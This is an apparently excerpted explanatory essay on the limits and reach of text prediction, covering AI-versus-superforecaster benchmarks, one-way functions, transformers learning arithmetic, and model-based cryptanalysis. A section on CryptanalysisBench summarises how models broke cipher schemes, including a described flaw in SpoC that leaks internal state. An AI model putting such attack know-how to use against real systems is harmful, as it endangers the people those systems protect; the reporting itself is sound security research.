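A system cannot recall the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which gathers new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets and statistical series. Its organisers drew the initial 1,000 questions from these, collected forecasts from models and people, and waited for the outcomes. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

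ForecastBench compares models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were among the most accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the superforecasters' median led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress at the rate models were improving. The institute, which runs the benchmark, extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from January 2026 to November 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a February 2026 survey by the institute, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028 and the median expert expected it by 2030.

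In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system is from Cassi AI, a British startup. The institute tested the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that if they were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the measured one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The *p*-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

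None of these figures is low enough to reject equality at the usual threshold of 0.05. This doesn't establish equality, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The figures of about 0.15 are much less consistent with parity than Cassi's. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for the machines.

ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, drawn from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions, drawn from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. The institute considers this more significant because market questions more often concern one-off events, so forecasters can't rely as much on past frequencies.

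Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same new questions. Metaculus chooses the bots by ranking all entrants on a separate set of questions. In the spring 2026 season, the two teams had 99 questions in common, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

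If the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

This is the difference between the two teams' log losses in another unit. Dividing by 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, converts it to bits. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for all six seasons with a human comparison:

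| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' extra loss, on the scale of a yes-or-no question (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 0.163 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 0.128 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 0.255 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 0.289 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.018 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.004 |

The bots fell further behind in early 2025, although the models had surely not become worse. The score depends on the season's questions and on how well the professionals do, so one season's change doesn't mean much. The change between mid-2025 and 2026 is much larger than the others, and the professionals' remaining lead could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935 for the summer season). The best people were still ahead of the bots individually. Wilson reports that professionals took the top four places in a combined summer ranking and six of the top ten, down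 from nine in the spring.

An AI nonetheless won the summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to the public, on 5 September 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

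The Cup is weaker evidence than the match between the two teams. It has only about fifty questions, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best available. The scoring also rewards forecasters for staying closest to the truth for longest, so a program that never forgets to update its forecasts has an advantage besides good judgment. Still, the result fits the trend. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argued in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close.

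Some people also cite trading profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. That is impressive, but a bot can search hundreds of markets for the few bad prices, which is different from forecasting a given question better than an expert. We also hear more about the bots that made money than those that lost it.

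### The case against parity

The most detailed criticism of ForecastBench is *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are good. Its main complaint is that the institute compares improving machines with a human score from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. To make their scores comparable, the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty, and it concedes that this extrapolation grows less reliable over time.

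The 2024 exercise may not have shown the superforecasters at their best either. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that they faced many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams, although earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. Each question had about eight forecasters on average, whereas Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts. Developers have since learned what kinds of dataset questions to expect and can prepare for them.

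The company also doubts that the question mix tests judgment. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on data series just as dataset questions do. The number of competing systems is also a concern. One respondent to the February survey pointed out that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

The Metaculus comparison addresses some of this. Its professionals are active, can talk to each other, and answer the same questions as the bots in the same weeks. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", but that describes the 2024 and 2025 seasons. In both 2026 seasons the margin was too small to distinguish from chance. The questions run for a few months at most, so the comparison doesn't show how machines would do over several years. A forecaster at Mantic, another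 British AI startup, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge there, but nobody has had time to test it properly.

Another objection is that forecasters may copy the current market price, which they may see on market questions and which is often a good forecast. In an earlier test that Good Judgment quotes, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and it submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared every forecaster on ForecastBench with the price it had received. By 11 August, 442 of those with enough finished questions had done worse than the price. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had beaten it. A Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest.

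This considerably weakens the July result on market questions. A system can approach the superforecasters' accuracy by repeating the market price in its prompt, which is easy for a text predictor and requires no foresight. But if the superforecasters could not beat the price either, these questions leave little room for anyone to show better judgment. To compare independent forecasts, the organisers would have to withhold the prices or use questions that have no market.

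According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* ran a small test of whether an AI could improve on a market, comparing an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on past interest-rate decisions by the US central bank. The AI only equalled the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The bank cut rates, but one meeting can't show whether the superforecasters' certainty was justified, because a forecaster who says 100% when the real chance is 93% will also usually look better than the market.

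The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. New human answers to current questions would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024, which is the weakest part of its claim. Good Judgment expects that the answers from another round on the old design would also go out of date. It would prefer an open contest with continual updates and questions from real decision-makers.

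### Where the skill comes from

All the leading systems in these contests contain language models that went through later training, and nearly all of them read recent news. Their success shows what people can build on top of a text predictor. How much of the forecasting skill comes from prediction itself is harder to say. (Forecasters often use "base model" more loosely, for any commercial model without a scaffold.)

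Metaculus compares models by running dozens of its own bots with the same prompt. Each bot usually searches the internet, makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them. In spring 2026, the bot using GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort came first among these, with an average score of 11.3 relative to the others. The same model scored 4.6 at the ordinary setting. In all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, the version with more reasoning did better, which would happen only once in 256 times if the setting made no difference. The pairs answered the same questions, so they are not quite independent, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. A model apparently leaves much of its information about an event out of its forecast unless it writes out some reasoning first.

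The evidence on search is mixed. Metaculus ran eleven bots on the model DeepSeek-R1 with different research setups, including one with no research. The bot without research did worse than the one using the news service AskNews, but their margins of error overlapped. By contrast, AIA Forecaster's error, measured by Brier score, was 3.6 times as high without its search tool in a live test. How much search helps probably depends on the question. If a question depends on last week's news, a model with an old knowledge cutoff has to estimate the current situation as well as the outcome. For an event that rarely happens, a long-run frequency works quite well.

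A scaffold is the program around a model that supplies search, tools, repeated runs and averaging. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, discards what is old or irrelevant, and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives the final probability. Scaffolds used to add little. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot with one simple prompt came second out of 96 on Metaculus, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th out of 173.

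In autumn 2025 the top five scaffolded bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was equivalent to roughly nine months of progress. By November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that specialised systems were about six months ahead of ordinary commercial models. If that is right, most of the improvement comes from the models, and scaffolds make it available sooner.

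Averaging helps only up to a point. In the summer season, the team of ten top bots almost equalled the professionals, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against them. Adding more forecasts cancels out independent mistakes but not mistakes that most of the bots share, and bad forecasters reduce the influence of good ones.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on questions whose outcomes are already known, rewarding it for the accuracy of its probabilities. In the original training task, the result in the match report was one token among 600, but here it accounts for the whole reward. Mantic fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in this way, and its score on old Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Foresight-32B, fine-tuned the same way, reached a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.179 on questions kept out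 of its training, against 0.211 for a general model seven times its size. These gains suggest that ordinary text prediction leaves some forecasting ability undeveloped.

### Tests on past events and on conditions

Mantic's figures come from a backtest, in which researchers give a model old questions and try to keep the outcomes from it. Backtests are quick and cheap, but leaks are hard to prevent. The model may have read about the event in training if its knowledge cutoff is later than its developers think. A search engine may return a page that somebody updated after the date it shows. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work either. In one study, the Brier scores of models that pretended not to know the outcome differed by 52% from those of models that did not know it.

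In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system and 0.0952 for the human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions (lower is better). The system led only after a statistical correction to its probabilities, which they did not apply to the crowd's. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999. The result did not hold up when another researcher, Danny Halawi, tried different questions. Critics also suspected that the system's search tool had returned articles written after the events. The parity results of 2026 don't have this problem because they come from live questions.

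Most live questions are about whether something will happen. People who make decisions often have conditional questions, about what will happen *if* they do something. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a benchmark to measure progress, but they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters in November 2026. Cassi disagrees, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, and says it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, but this is the company's account of its own product.

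The training objective may explain the weakness. Text records what happened after the winning party took office, so training penalizes a model for predicting it badly. There is no such record of what the losing party would have done to the economy, so a model can learn about that only indirectly, from similar cases and people's arguments. Even a correct conditional forecast is not enough to decide what to do. For example, a recession might be more likely if the opposition wins simply because voters turn to the opposition when they see a recession coming.

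### How much of the future anyone can know

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than the best human forecasters at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the events themselves involve chance, and that trained people are already close to this limit. Their comparison allows people to work in teams and use simple automated tools, so a machine that beat one unaided expert would not refute their prediction.

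The idea has an exact form. If an event has probability *q* given the available information, and a forecaster gives it probability *f*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

No forecaster can reduce *q*(1 − *q*), which corresponds to the entropy term in log loss. The other term, (*f* − *q*)², is the forecaster's own error. If *q* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and a person who says 60% expects 0.22, so no forecaster, however intelligent, could improve on that person's expected score by more than 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that the best human teams already have a very small (*f* − *q*)² on geopolitical questions.

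The argument is serious, but *q* depends on what the forecaster has had the chance to find out and is not a fixed property of the event. In the football example, anyone who knew only the base rate would take all 0.971 bits for irreducible error, yet better use of the opening paragraphs removed 0.125 bits. A system that read every local newspaper in a country might have a *q* closer to 0 or 1 than a team of people who read a few. The best forecasters have moved the apparent limit before. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

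Some limits hold for every forecaster. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. Politics may have similar limits, but nobody has located them, and we can't tell from current scores how far away they are.

According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasting scores should settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if the machines match the best human forecasters and then level off, but their prediction will have failed if the machines continue well past that point. The post says there should be a good indication within a year and a decisive answer after two. So far the machines have reached about the human level, which both views predicted.

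Scores could also plateau because every system copies the same market prices, or because the questions are too easy to separate good forecasters from better ones. One check would be to average the machines' forecasts with those of the best human teams. If both were near the limit, the average could hardly beat either. If the average clearly beat both, each must have had information or judgment that the other lacked, and there would still be error to remove.

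Testing the prediction would also take more questions than current tournaments include. In spring 2026, the Metaculus comparison had 99 shared questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a one-point lead would take around 1,300. The questions would have to be about geopolitics, and the human side would have to be a current team with its own tools.

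## Reversing computations that are easy in one direction

Chance limits every forecast, however good the forecaster. In some other passages, the preceding text completely determines what comes next, and the only difficulty is computing it.

The clearest examples use one-way functions, which are quick to compute but which nobody knows a feasible way to invert. In the exact definition, "quick" means polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An attacker sees *f*(*x*) for a random input *x* and has to find any input that gives the same output. If *f* is one-way, every polynomial-time attack's chance of success falls below one over any fixed power of the length as the inputs get longer, so a function that is hard to invert only for a few inputs doesn't qualify.

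Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. Primes of 512 bits have 154 or 155 decimal digits, and multiplying two of them by the school method takes about 24,000 single-digit multiplications. O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, give the running time of the best known method for recovering the primes from their product *n*. Leaving out a small correction in the exponent, it is

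exp[1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)]

Factoring the product of two 512-bit primes would take roughly 10²⁶ steps with the fastest publicly known classical method. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this difficulty. The product has about 1,024 bits, and the largest RSA number that anyone has publicly factored has 896.

Hashing is the other common example. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and cryptographers design it so that changing one letter scrambles the whole result. Websites store hashes of their users' passwords, so a thief who steals the hashes still has to find the passwords that produced them.

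### The answer comes last

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes followed by the primes, and a list that gives each hash before the text it came from. Whoever wrote the web page started with the primes, so they didn't have to factor anything. Teachers do the same when they choose the roots 2 and 3, set *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 as an exercise, and print the roots at the back of the book.

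Suppose that the primes are random and have 512 bits each. About one in 355 numbers of that size is prime, so there are roughly 2^502.5 primes to choose from, and a randomly chosen one has an entropy of about 502.5 bits. Once the text has given the product, only two primes are possible, and the remaining uncertainty about which one the writer put first is 1 bit.

A predictor that cannot factor has to spread its probability over nearly all the primes of that size. The size of the product rules some of them out, but this saves less than a bit on average. The predictor's loss on the first prime is therefore about 502 bits, and all but 1 of those bits are excess loss. The second prime then takes only a division. If the writer prints the primes first, predicting the product takes only a multiplication:

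| Order of the row | Number | Entropy given what precedes it (bits) | Computation that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product first | Product | about 1,004 | very little |
| | First prime | 1 | factoring |
| | Second prime | 0 | division |
| Primes first | First prime | about 502.5 | recognising primes |
| | Second prime | about 502.5 | recognising primes |
| | Product | 0 | multiplication |

The row has a total entropy of about 1,005 bits in either order, because it contains the same information. The order would not affect an ideal predictor, but it makes a difference of about 500 bits for a predictor with limited computation.

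Learning to factor would save a model many bits on each of these rows, but the rows are so rare that it would barely reduce the total loss. In the football example, sorting the games saved 0.125 bits per result, so factoring a single row saves as much as sorting the games does over about 4,000 match reports. But suppose a model loses 2 bits per token on a training corpus of 10¹³ tokens, and the corpus contains 10,000 of these rows. Their avoidable loss is about 5 million bits out of 20 trillion, or 2.5 parts in 10 million.

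A model might achieve even that small reduction in loss without learning to factor. If the same rows appear several times in training, it can memorise them. The 10,000 first primes take up less than a megabyte, so memorising them is by far the easier way to reduce the loss.

Hashes vary much more in how hard they are to reverse. If a list gives the hash of a password made of eight random lower-case letters, an ordinary program could try all of the roughly 200 billion possibilities, but a predictor that can't search through them loses 37.6 bits when predicting the password. The hash of the word "password" is on so many web pages that a model may remember which word produced it. A long text shares its hash with a great many other texts, and an ideal predictor would have to find them all and judge which one a person was most likely to have written.

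### Limits on any efficient predictor

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it, and they do a limited amount of work per token. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove that this limited work isn't enough to predict some texts, no matter how much data and computation go into training. Their proof depends on an unproved assumption that most researchers accept.

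One example uses logical formulas whose variables can be true or false. Each text consists of a formula followed by a list of values that makes it true. Checking a finished text is easy, since it only requires substituting the values into the formula, but predicting the first value is harder because the model has to determine whether any solution begins with "true".

To see how hard this can be, suppose someone wants to know whether a formula *F* has a solution. They add a switch variable, *S*, and write a new formula that holds if either *S* and all the other variables are false, or *S* is true and *F* is satisfied. The new formula always has a solution, so it can appear in the text. If *S* is the first variable, "true" has a probability above zero only if *F* has a solution. A model with accurate probabilities would therefore determine in one step whether *F* has a solution.

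Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Lin and colleagues assume that no fast program can solve NP-complete problems, even with a moderately sized table of hints for each input length (formally, that NP is not contained in P/poly). A language model's parameters are such a table. If the assumption holds, the model would need an impractically long running time or an impractical number of parameters to get the probabilities of long enough texts right, even to within a constant factor.

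Lin and colleagues show that a model can get around the theorem and produce these texts if it first generates some hidden text, which it later discards. It can choose the values first and then write a formula to fit them, much as the maker of the web page chose her primes before multiplying them. But the model still can't predict such texts well when somebody else wrote them, because it has no efficient way to calculate their probability.

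*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) contains a related theorem based on a weaker assumption, P ≠ NP. If we keep only the outputs of an efficient autoregressive model that pass some easily checked test, then in certain cases no efficient autoregressive model can reproduce the resulting distribution exactly.

These theorems don't settle the case of factoring, because most researchers doubt that factoring is NP-complete. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider documents of the form "The prime factors of *m* are *p*₁ × *p*₂", where the primes are random. A model that could complete such documents could factor *m*. Cao and Vempala assume that every polynomial-time method fails on at least 99% of these products once the primes are long enough. It follows that the statistical distance between the output of any efficient language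 model and the real documents is at least 0.99, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

This is consistent with the main result of the same paper, although the two seem to conflict. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising log loss gives a model whose output no small checking program can distinguish from real text by looking at *k* tokens at a time. Multiplying the two printed primes takes only a small program, so the trained model would apparently have to factor. But while the proof bounds the model's size by a polynomial in *k*, its limit on the model's running time grows at least exponentially with *k*, which leaves enough time to factor by brute force. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which real training may not do.

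Training can fail even if a small, fast model could make the predictions. Imagine a page of messages encrypted with a single RSA key, each followed by the original message. A model with the private key stored in its parameters would predict the originals perfectly. But anyone with the public key can make as many of these pairs as they like by encrypting their own messages. If a fast learning method could extract the decryption rule from the pairs, an eavesdropper could use it to break the cipher. So if RSA is secure, no fast learning method can do this, even with a larger corpus. Kearns and Valiant (1989) used this argument in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* to show that some quite simple kinds of rule are hard to learn from examples.

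The entropy calculation for the row of primes needs no conjecture, because a product determines its prime factors whether or not anyone can find them. But the results about computational limits all depend on conjectures, since nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, that factoring is hard, or that any one-way function exists. Peter Shor's algorithm would factor numbers quickly on a large quantum computer, so the assumption that factoring is hard applies only to ordinary computers. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we need experiments to find out how many digits a particular model can handle.

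### Learning without partial credit

Some computations don't help prediction until they are complete. No small change to the model then reduces the loss, so training has no direction in which to adjust it.

Suppose each line of a text has 50 random bits, followed by a final bit that shows whether a fixed, secret set of 20 of them adds up to an odd number. A model that adds up only 19 of those 20 predicts the final bit correctly half the time, because the bit it left out is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It does no better than a model that ignores the 50 bits, so the loss doesn't show that it has nearly found the rule.

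Partial knowledge reduces the loss slightly more on the row of primes. A model that treats the first prime as an arbitrary 512-bit number has a loss of 511 bits on it. Learning that such a prime can't end in 5 or an even digit saves about 1.3 bits, and knowing which numbers are prime saves about 8.5 in total.

The next improvement is much harder to reach. Given the product and the leading half of one prime, Coppersmith's method recovers the rest in polynomial time. During training, a model predicts each digit after seeing the true digits before it, so a model that had learned this method would need to guess only the first half of the prime. Its loss would be about 255 bits instead of 502, even though it couldn't factor the product. But Coppersmith's method is advanced number theory, and learning only part of it would probably not reduce the loss.

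O'Donoghue and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed something like this when they trained models only to factor numbers. The models are transformers, like nearly all language models, but they work by diffusion. They fill in all the hidden bits of both factors and then revise them many times, instead of writing digits in order. In training, the researchers hid stretches of the factors and often left other bits visible, so a model could reduce its loss by copying the visible bits and doing some local arithmetic. The researchers calculated that these methods alone would bring the loss down to about 0.262. Models solved no problems at any point in training where their loss was above that level, but their success rate rose sharply once it fell below.

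The results depended heavily on the size of the factors. The table gives the share of 1,024 unseen products that the models factored correctly, without any help from other programs:

| Maximum bits per factor | With 1,024 revision steps | With 16,384 revision steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 34 | 0% | 0% |

Even the best result is modest. Dividing by every odd number in turn finds a 15-bit factor in at most 16,384 divisions. The model took the same number of steps, each requiring far more computation than a division, and failed to factor one product in eight. There are only about 3,500 primes of up to 15 bits, and all of them had appeared many times in other products during its training.

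Each additional bit roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given loss. If the doubling continued up to 512 bits, the training needed would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that their models had learned something close to brute-force search rather than any of the faster algorithms.

The researchers nevertheless claim in their abstract that factoring 68-bit numbers is a new record for machine learning. They succeeded once in 15,523 attempts, when the model guessed the leading bits of a factor and Coppersmith's method computed the rest. By their own calculation, random guesses of about the right size would give 0.62 successes on average. One success is therefore no evidence that the model can factor numbers of this length, and the researchers say much the same in the body of the paper.

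### Arithmetic and ciphers that models have learned

Transformers do better on problems that they can solve a piece at a time. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, François Charton (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. The models learned a growing list of divisors and answered with the largest one on the list that divided both numbers. If a model had learned 2 but not 7, it would answer 2 when the right answer was 14. The first divisors the models learned depended on the base in which the numbers were written, since in base 10, for example, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5.

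When Charton drew the training numbers uniformly, the models learned at most 38 of the first 100 possible answers. They learned 73 when he included more small numbers in the examples, and 91 when he also made large answers more common than they would naturally be. Euclid's algorithm gives the right answer every time, but the models did not learn it. A problem can evidently be easy to compute but hard to learn completely from examples.

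Models sometimes find a general method. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. The model first memorised its examples, and after much more training it also got unseen sums right. The researchers found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, which works because remainders return to zero after 112, just as a full turn returns to its starting angle. However, modular addition is easy to reverse, and the whole table has fewer than 13,000 entries.

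Learned arithmetic has come closest to cryptography in a series of attacks on lattice problems, on which several newer encryption schemes depend. The attacker sees many lists of random numbers, each with a sum computed using the same secret weights. A small error is added to each sum, and only the remainder after division by a fixed number is kept. In *SALSA* (2022), Wenger, Chen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict this result from the list. When it began to do better than chance, they tested it on specially chosen lists to find the weights. The attack worked on small problems in which nearly all the weights were zero. Each sum then depends on only a few numbers, so knowing some of the weights already improves a model's predictions. Later versions tackled larger problems after a conventional program had simplified the data, but they still needed unusually simple secrets.

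Language models have also learned some ciphers from ordinary text. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and a line of code can undo it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. GPT-4 was also far more accurate with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with shifts that are rare in text.

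A program following the general rule would be equally accurate in all these cases. GPT-4's results look more like what we would expect from the training objective, since rare shifts and odd sentences contribute very little to the average loss. In a 2024 follow-up study, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, which had further training in written reasoning, was much more accurate but still did better when the answer was likely text.

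Modern ciphers are designed to be impractical to reverse without the key. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a test in which seven models had to decrypt texts directly, with at most 1,536 tokens of output. They scored close to zero on text encrypted with RSA. This result is weak evidence about the models' ability, because a person without the key would have scored no better.

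### When the model can run a program

A chatbot that can run code can factor a 60-digit number by writing a few lines that call a factoring program and then copying the result. A chatbot that factors such a number correctly has probably not done so just by predicting digits. To write the code, the model draws on text that explains how to factor, and the computer does the computation that the model could not do itself.

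Current models are good at tasks of this broader kind. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions, proofs and capture-the-flag challenges, in which players exploit a planted weakness. The leading models matched or beat human experts at recalling concepts, writing routine proofs and exploiting common weaknesses.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 cryptographic schemes whose weaknesses nobody had planted. Most of the schemes had been candidates in competitions to choose US government encryption standards. Each model received a scheme's source code and a computer to work on, and had to write a program that broke the scheme. A separate system then ran the program against fresh secrets.

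Forty-nine of the schemes had known practical attacks, and the models broke between 65% (GLM-5.2) and 86% (Claude Mythos 5) of them. The models may have reproduced some of these attacks from their training text. To check for this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Researchers published an efficient attack on its central function in May 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. The attack requires the function's output for one secret under many public settings. In a separate study with six models, four recovered the secret under at least one limit on the number of settings. None of the six reproduced the main method in the published paper, so the successful ones probably worked out their own methods.

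The other 142 schemes were harder. At full strength, the five models together broke 14 of them. Ten of the breaks exploited programming errors in the supplied code, and two exploited gaps in the specification. The other two exploited real flaws in the designs.

One flaw was in SpoC, a scheme that encrypts messages and protects them from tampering. SpoC skips a scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each noticed that two requests, one of them with an empty message, reveal the scheme's entire internal state. Every later step is reversible, so an attacker can work backwards to the key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of this flaw. Mythos 5 also broke the KINDI scheme by exploiting a false step in its published security proof.

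Where a design had no such flaw, the models usually made no progress. They often gave the problem to a general-purpose solver, which ran out of time. This happened when Mythos 5 looked for two inputs with the same hash in weakened versions of the hash functions Skein and MD6. The study could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because of their safety restrictions, which is an important gap.

### The dispute over the hash example

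Yudkowsky conceded from the start that GPT would not predict the factors of large numbers. His critics thought this made the example useless. They argued that cryptographers design hashes so that nothing can invert them, so nobody should expect a neural network to become superhuman by learning to invert them. Another objection was that a model could predict a list of hashes and texts by memorising it, which takes no intelligence. Some people who accept the argument still dislike the example because they think it makes superhuman prediction look remote, when models are likely to gain more ordinary advantages much sooner, such as noticing statistical patterns in text that no person has thought about.

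The critics are right about real models. O'Donoghue and colleagues trained models with up to 12 billion parameters on nothing but factoring, and the models got no further than a pocket calculator could. A language model sees such rows only occasionally, and its training offers almost no reward for progress on them. The complaint about memorising holds only for rows that the model has already seen.

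None of this weakens Yudkowsky's claim about the training objective. A model that could factor would have a lower loss on the row of primes than any person, including the person who made the list, and this is true even if no model ever learns to factor.

A hash, however, is close to the worst possible guide to what models will actually learn. Training finds regularities in text, and cryptographers have worked hard to remove every regularity that would help. SpoC is more informative because its designers missed one. The weakness followed from the published description, but apparently no person had reported it before two models did. Those models had further training after learning to predict text and could run code, so we can't credit the discovery to text prediction alone.

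## Inferring the author and circumstances behind a text

A person who writes a text knows who she is, what has happened to her and what she wants from the reader. A predictor has to infer these things from her words, because they affect which words come next. Suppose that a blogger who has always described her weekends with "we" starts writing "I". This makes it more likely, but not certain, that she and her partner have separated. A predictor that allows for a separation will do better on her later posts, even if she never mentions one.

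### An average over possible writers

Let *c* stand for one possible set of hidden circumstances, such as who is writing and why. The ideal probability for the next token *x* is

*P*(*x* | text) = Σ *P*(*c* | text) × *P*(*x* | *c*, text)

The predictor works out how likely *x* would be under each possible set of circumstances *c*, then averages the results, giving more weight to circumstances that fit the text so far. After each new word, it updates the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old weight of each *c* by the probability of that word under *c*, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

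On a made-up forum about renting, tenants write 80% of the posts and landlords write the rest. Each post contains the words "the rent is too", followed by "high" or "low". Tenants write "high" 95% of the time and landlords 30% of the time. Before reading a post, the predictor should give "high" a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82.

Now suppose that the post begins by calling the home "the property", as 60% of landlords do but only 10% of tenants. The weights become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a tenant and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a landlord, or 0.4 and 0.6 after rescaling. Later the writer uses the phrase "between lets", which is ten times as common among landlords.

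| Text so far | Tenant | Landlord | Probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| "the property" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| "the property", "between lets" | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.34 |

If the next word is "low", these two phrases have reduced the loss on it from 2.5 bits to 0.6, although neither mentions the price. A predictor that always knew which kind of person was writing would save about 0.27 bits on this word on average. Sorting the football games saved less than half as much, and only on one word per report. Knowing the author also helps predict the vocabulary, spelling and opinions in the rest of the post, so training rewards this kind of inference much more steadily than it rewards forecasting.

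The formula gives the best probabilities, but a real model may approximate them without adding up the terms one by one.

### Predicting someone's mistakes

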